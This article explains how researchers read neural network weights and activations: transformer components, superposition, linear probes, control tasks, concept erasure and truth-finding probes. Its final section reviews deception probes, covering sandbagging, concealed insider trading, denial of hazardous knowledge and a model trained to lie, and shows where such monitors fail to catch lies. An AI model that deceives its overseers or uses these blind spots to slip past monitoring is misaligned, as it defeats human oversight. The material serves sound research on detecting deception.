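# Reading the weights and activations of trained neural networks

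## What the numbers inside a trained network are

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its developers choose the layout of the calculation, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The resulting numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same for every input. Running the network on an input also produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input.

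Anyone with a copy of a network can print its exact weights and activations, but working out what they mean is much harder. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms their models have learned, and almost never do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms, hoping to predict how a model will behave on untried inputs and to catch dangerous behavior that ordinary testing misses.

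### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, one neuron and one output. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight) and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose training has produced the weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 3. Then the neuron's activation a and the output y are

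a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

y = 3a

For the input (3, 1), the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4 and the output is 12. For the input (1, 4), the sum is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and the output is also 0. The activation changed with the input, while the weights stayed the same.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

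The calculation begins with the embedding, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. In small models the vector has hundreds of entries, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. Each layer has an attention part followed by a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network):

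h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each step only adds, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts added. (The equations leave out normalization, a rescaling step.) In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central to the field because it lets researchers divide a model's computation into contributions from separate components.

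Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one weight matrix to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position so far by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The dot product of the query with each key is that position's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head averages the values according to those shares, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. For example, in a text that has already mentioned "Harriet Quimby", a head at a second "Harriet" might assign most of the total to the earlier "Quimby" and add a vector that makes "Quimby" more likely to be the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found heads of roughly this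 sort, which they called induction heads, in small models with at least two attention layers.

The MLP works on each position separately. Its neurons resemble the one in the hand-worked network, except that each has one input for every entry in the residual stream and a vector of output weights instead of a single one. The neuron's activation scales that vector, and the layer adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Newer models often vary this pattern, for instance with mixture-of-experts layers, in which only some blocks of neurons run on each token.

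After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A transformer with no layers, just an embedding followed by an unembedding, would predict from the current token alone, so its predictions could at best reflect which tokens tend to follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything that depends on earlier text must come from the layers in between.

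### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

A neuron in a real model is labeled only by an index, such as layer 12, neuron 1907. If x₁ were a borrower's income and x₂ the borrower's debts, a person could interpret the neuron in the hand-worked network as responding when income is high relative to debt. That interpretation depends on knowing what the inputs are, but deep inside a large network, a neuron's inputs are sums of contributions from thousands of other unlabeled parts. Training optimizes only the final outputs, so nothing forces any single number inside the network to match a human concept.

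The numbers also have no fixed scale. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias, to 4, −2 and −2, and halving its output weight, to 1.5, doesn't change the output for any input. For the input (3, 1), the activation rises from 4 to 8, but the output is still 12. This works because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for S-shaped activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, preserves the output for any activation function, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

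Larger networks have more of these symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogs many of them. In an attention head, you can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix, make a compensating change to the key matrix, and get exactly the same scores. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) combines reordering the MLP neurons, rearranging the heads and rotating the whole residual stream in one transformer layer, without changing the function the layer computes.

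Some of this ambiguity does little harm. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, which the change leaves the same, so researchers can study the product instead of the two matrices. The freedom to rotate the residual stream matters more, because it means that an individual entry, such as the seventh, has no special standing. But rotating the MLP neurons would generally change the result, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron means, though there may be no simple answer.

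Activations have the same problem. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on XOR, a task where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. They then compared networks by how similar the activations were for each pair of inputs. Among networks with more neurons than the task needs, some computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. They also found networks with closely matching patterns that computed different functions. One simple way to get such results is to add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, which changes the activations but not the output.

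The proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer. They also give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, so networks produced by ordinary training may be less arbitrary than the worst case. Still, a pattern in the activations is weak evidence about the computation until someone checks what the later weights do with it.

### Features, directions and superposition

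The search for readable units inside networks is about forty years old. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network could spread a concept over many units, and Hinton showed that networks can learn such distributed representations. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized the filters of an image network and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper layers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out the Circuits program, which treated image networks as readable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers soon applied the approach to language models.

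The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. "Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, considers three. The first is any function of the input, but that would include even an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second is any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had learned and chemists didn't yet recognize. The paper tentatively adopts the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. More commonly, the word is used loosely to mean any property of the input or of the computation that the network represents.

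How does a network represent one? According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. The activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of a feature and each a is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also a structural argument. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in one step, while a feature stored in some more tangled way would take several.

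The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that directions are the best description of every concept, and a weak version, that they describe only some concepts well. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version because simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts, and adding a direction to the activations can change behavior in the expected way. They also list counterexamples to the strong version, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

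Many neurons respond to more than one feature, although if features are directions, the simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond strongly to both cats and cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads and neurons in animal brains are also polysemantic.

The most influential explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colors in a plane. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each color is the dot product of the activation vector with that color's direction. Each direction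 has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others. If red alone is present at strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. The same works for green and blue, so two dimensions can store three features without error when only one is present at a time.

Errors appear when several features are present together. With red and green both at strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so a ReLU keeps the right pair but at half strength. When all three are equally strong, the vectors cancel, and no method can tell the result from a blank input. A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, maps to the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active at once. With sparse features, it can represent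 many more features than dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Small networks can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane is an equilateral triangle, as in the color example.

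*Toy Models of Superposition* calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, such as large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that language models use superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features on two separate neurons. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and don't overlap. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for every feature. They conclude that superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, which researchers who interpret single neurons directly now dispute.

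### Four questions about a finding

When a researcher reports that a language model represents whether a text is in French, the claim could mean several things. There are four separate questions: whether the information is present in the activations, whether the network uses it, how the network computes it and acts on it, and whether the account is complete. Good evidence on one question can leave the others open. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, and the same point applies to their scale.

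If a simple classifier can tell French from other languages using only a network's activations, then the activations contain information about the language. Sparse dictionaries, which split activations into many candidate features, and methods that turn activations into words can also suggest what information is present, including information nobody thought to look for. A failed prediction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the classifier may have been the wrong kind. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a network stores two features, each either on or off, as a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU makes mistakes only when both features are on, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare, but the best linear decoder explains just half of the variation in each feature, however rare they are.

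To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations. They might remove the French direction and see whether the model stops continuing in French, or add it during an English text and see whether the model switches to French. If the behavior changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect, though other directions may have one too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests but may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

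Explaining how the network produces and uses the French signal requires tracing which heads and neurons compute it from the tokens, which later ones respond to it, and what the weights between them do. Researchers call the resulting map of parts and connections a circuit. The evidence for a circuit comes from intervening on several parts at once and from analyzing the weight matrices directly. A convincing account should also predict what happens in cases not used to build it, which is the top level on Shi and colleagues' scale.

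Completeness is the hardest to establish. One test is to replace part of the network with the computation that the proposed account describes and measure how much of the original performance remains. Poor performance shows that something is missing, but good performance is less conclusive, because the replacement can produce the right outputs by a different computation, and the test may not include the inputs on which the two differ. An account can also describe one pathway correctly but omit others that produce the same behavior. Such omissions matter most when the claim is that something is absent, for example that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, because a single missed pathway would make the claim false.

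## Predicting a property from activations with probes

Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They take little compute to train and are widely used, but researchers have argued for years about what a successful probe shows.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for French, a researcher runs the network on some French and English sentences and saves the activation vector h from one layer and one token position. The network's own weights stay fixed. Each vector gets a label, 1 for French and 0 for English. The researcher then looks for a direction w and an offset b that make the score

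s = w·h + b

positive for French and negative for English. One way is to take the difference between the average French vector μ₁ and the average English vector μ₀:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2

The offset puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The other common choice is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability that the sentence is French,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

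and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p on the French examples and −log(1 − p) on the English ones. A property with more than two values, such as part of speech, needs one score per value and a softmax over the scores.

Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the French sentences give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and the English ones give (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so w = (3, 1) and b = −9, and all six scores have the right sign. Logistic regression needs a penalty on large weights here, because a straight line separates the two groups perfectly and the weights would otherwise grow without limit. With a very light penalty, it finds a direction close to (2, −1) and a boundary near 2h₁ − h₂ = 3.5, which also classifies all six correctly. The directions differ because logistic regression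 depends mostly on the examples nearest the boundary, while the averages count every example equally.

The last step is to test the probe on examples that were not used to train it. Suppose two new French sentences give (4, 1) and (4, 4), and two new English ones give (1, 2) and (2, 4). The difference-of-means scores are 4, 7, −4 and 1, so that probe misclassifies the last sentence as French and is 75% accurate. Logistic regression classifies all four correctly. Both directions fit the training examples perfectly, yet they are 45 degrees apart. So a direction can predict a property well without being the one the network uses.

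### What early probes found, layer by layer

Researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors in 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to every layer of image networks. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, linear probes trained to predict the class were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. The error fell at almost every step in between, even though training had pushed only the final layer to make the classes easy to separate.

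Alain and Bengio attribute this to the layers making the information easier to use, since a layer can't add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network that they had deliberately made too deep, with a connection that skipped the first half of the layers. The network learned to classify handwritten digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers.

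Linguists and language-processing researchers took up the method at about the same time. Between 2016 and 2019 they trained probes for sentence length, verb tense, parts of speech and grammatical relations, among other properties. Many of these studies used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a word embedding, or BERT, a transformer from the same year trained to fill in masked words. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) reran a standard set of these tests on ELMo. The table gives their probes' accuracy in percent. For the last column, they kept the trained embedding but replaced the weights above it with random ones.

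| Property | Embedding only | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 77.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| Type of named entity | 92.3 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 | 69.1 |

Probes do better on layers that combine a word with its context than on the embedding alone, especially when the property depends on other words. But they also do well on the random layers, and for part of speech they come within about two points of their results on the trained ones. Alain and Bengio had seen something similar in a small digit classifier, whose random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the property.

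### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe is a trained model, so it might learn to tag parts of speech for itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. If "ran" drew tag 17, then every occurrence of "ran" had tag 17, whatever the sentence. Nothing about English grammar helps with this control task, so a probe can only do well by memorizing the tag of each word. They defined selectivity as

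selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech but far better at memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the usual way to restrain it, didn't help.

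Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had concluded that the first represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify from it.

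A control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by inferring a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

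Voita and Titov proposed a measure that accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, sending that label takes one bit, and if the probability is 0.9, it takes about 0.15 bits. The description length is the total number of bits, including the bits needed to give Bob a trained probe, since he doesn't start with one.

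One way to calculate it is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a short code. The other method sends the probe's weights explicitly, using more bits for weights that need more precision. It prunes neurons whose weights take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels.

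On ELMo's word embedding, a large probe was more accurate on the random control tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the control tags had a longer description length, at 267 kilobits against 163. Pruning left the control probe with 214 and 137 neurons in its two hidden layers, and the part-of-speech probe with 33 and 49. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real parts of speech in all ten.

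### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be simple. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a tag T, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. No probe can have an average log loss below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

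Their next argument undermines probing more broadly. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so in principle someone could recover each sentence from its activations. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so we would learn only about English from a perfect probe, not about BERT.

The experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activations. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. BERT's activations determine the word, so they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does, and the results for the other six languages reflect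 imperfect probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in such a comparison is the difference between the two probes' errors, so it is small when the two errors are about equal.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the reply that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract. They call for a precise definition of ease, and note that counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough. Description length is one way to measure ease. The lion example supports the same reply, since equal information can be far from equally useful. Linear probes are especially interesting because a neuron in the next layer could pick up the same information in a single step. The objection is right that the mere presence of information means little, but a simple probe tests whether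 the information is easy to extract, which is useful to know. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, along with control tasks.

### Information that the network does not use

A network may not use information that a probe can easily extract from its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, both sentences were always in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the sentence vectors for tense, where guessing would be 50% accurate. In one type of network, the probe was 82.79% accurate after this restricted training and 82.93% accurate after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

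Much of the information came from the word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues began with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but remained nearly the same for both kinds of training. They also trained a network to predict whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

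Testing for use requires changing the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, a test whose name refers to making a network forget, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse its word predictions became. To remove a direction w from a vector h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

In the two-dimensional example, removing the difference-of-means direction (3, 1) moves both the French average (4, 2) and the English average (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6). Removing the logistic regression direction (2, −1) moves them to (1.6, 3.2) and (0.6, 1.2), so a new probe could still tell the languages apart. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes its directions until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.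 They also removed an equal number of random directions as a control.

BERT's final layer predicted a word correctly 94% of the time when the word was visible in the input. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered that to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Accuracy fell most for words such as "and" and "of", and some of the predictions changed to words like "rotate" and "say". A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of removal on word prediction.

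Elazar and colleagues also used the method to challenge an earlier account of BERT's layers. In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues had argued that BERT works through the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline, handling parts of speech early. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could read parts of speech from every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When they masked the word in the input, layer 3 and the layers around it mattered much more. The layer where a property is easiest to read can differ from the layer where it matters most.

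Iterative removal took out too much to support some of these conclusions. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. They then tried more precise methods, including one called LEACE. After they used LEACE to remove detailed part-of-speech information, accuracy was 71%, compared with 12% in the original study. After they removed the same number of random directions instead, it was 94%. BERT does seem to use part-of-speech information, but most of the damage in the original study came from losing other information.

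*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves exactly what linear removal requires. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual convex loss functions, if and only if every class has the same average activation. This is why one projection was enough in the French example when it made the averages coincide. Of all the linear ways to make the averages equal, LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least:

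r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, P projects onto a single direction.

Even with this guarantee, a nonlinear classifier may still detect the property, and so may the network's later layers, which are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still help rank examples by the property when the averages are equal. If three French sentences score −1, −1 and 2 and three English ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but an English sentence outranks a French one two times out of three. Information removed from one layer may also reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers,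 with the words unmasked, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy. So the network may still be using the property even if its behavior doesn't change after an erasure.

### Probing without labels

All these methods need labeled examples, which is a problem when people don't know the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a language model's representation of truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

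The method starts with yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It collects the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from that group and does the same for "no", so that a probe can't simply detect which word is there. It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", by minimizing

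(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so someone has to decide that separately.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate when a prompt led a model to answer incorrectly. This raised hopes of detecting what a model represents as true even when its output is false. Later work on deception probes shared this goal.

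But a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that it can do so using any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, it could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof allows probes of any form, so it doesn't show that a linear probe would find such a solution in practice, but their experiments showed that this can happen. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the method often learned to detect which word was present instead of which answer was true. When they added the opinion of a fictional character named Alice, it could learn to predict Alice's opinion.

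Contrast-consistent search may still find truth when truth is the most prominent property that fits. The loss can't show whether this has happened, because it is equally low for a probe that has found something else. Checking requires questions with known answers, and a probe that succeeds on those may not track truth on questions people can't answer.

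## How probes hold up on new data

Researchers tested most of the probes described so far on the same kind of data they had used for training. A probe that monitors a deployed model has to work on conversations that differ from its training examples, often in unexpected ways. Lie detection is especially hard because researchers can train a probe on lies they instructed a model to tell, but they most want to catch the lies it tells without being instructed to.

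### A deception probe trained on simple facts

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on short factual statements and tested it on more elaborate deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). Each training pair contained the same statement twice, once with instructions to the model that began "Pretend you are an honest person" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest" (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026).

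The researchers wrote the statement into the model's reply themselves and collected activations from every token of the reply except the last five. The probe's input therefore included activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that would make the statement true or false. They trained a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction the model had received.

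The test settings included sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, and concealing insider trading. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, which is surprisingly good for a probe trained only on simple facts. But the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and in later tests, probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

### Tests on more kinds of lies

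Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by four open-weight models. A lie is a statement the model believes to be false, where its beliefs are whatever it consistently asserts when it has no pressure to lie. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a dataset in which a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

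The benchmark sets each probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing on most of the datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model that has been shown to know the answer to a hazardous question denies knowing it. A language model that judged the transcripts did best on the benchmark overall but couldn't detect these lies, because the text alone doesn't show what the model knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which read layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12.

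Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on layer 40. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on this dataset but detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when every lie scores below a threshold chosen on other data.

The probe's ranking of the replies was partly due to their wording. Denials of knowledge made up 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.779. The best few percent of random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies.

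Natarajan and colleagues tested probes trained on the original honest and deceptive prompts on Gemma-2-9B. The mean AUROC across ten datasets was 0.689. It was 0.984 in a game where the model was told to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure models to contradict what they otherwise say. But probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore detect these lies from the activations, but training on simple facts had produced a probe with a different direction.

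Lie detectors can also do worse when the model wasn't instructed to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for two Llama models separated truthful replies from instructed lies with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROCs were only 0.53 to 0.72 for lies told without an added instruction. A probe may therefore be detecting the instruction more than the lie.

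### Why lies can score below chance

An AUROC of 0.12, where guessing gives 0.5, means that a truth probe ranks most pairs of a lie and an honest reply in the wrong order, so its scores contain information about which replies are lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce this result. A score this low is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

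The argument uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and say the opposite to a rival. Suppose its activations have two entries. The first is 1 if the true bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 if the model is about to say 1, and 0 otherwise. A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe to predict the true bit, using only the two ally rows below. The resulting probe has weights w = (1, 2) and bias b = −2.5.

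| Speaker | True bit | About to be said | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 2.5 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | −2.5 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | −1.5 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) | 1.5 |

The probe is right on both ally rows and wrong on both rival rows. Among the rival rows, the one whose true bit is 0 gets the higher score, so the AUROC for truth is 0, even though the first entry still contains the true bit. The same scores predict what the model will say with an AUROC of 1. The two AUROCs always add up to 1 on rival trials because the two labels are opposites.

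The researcher could not have told from the ally rows that the probe would fail on rival rows. If the first entry were 2 instead of 1 when active, and the second 1 instead of 2, the ally scores would still be 2.5 and −2.5, but the probe would get both rival rows right. In the ally rows, "true" and "about to be said" are the same label, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Adding the rival rows to the training data, labeled with the true bit, gives w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5, which is correct on all four rows.

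Jayabahu tested probes on a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. With Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained under different prompts were both perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

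The game is simpler than real monitoring. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may be reading a copy of it. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, including labeled lies, which are often unavailable in practice. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures in other studies.

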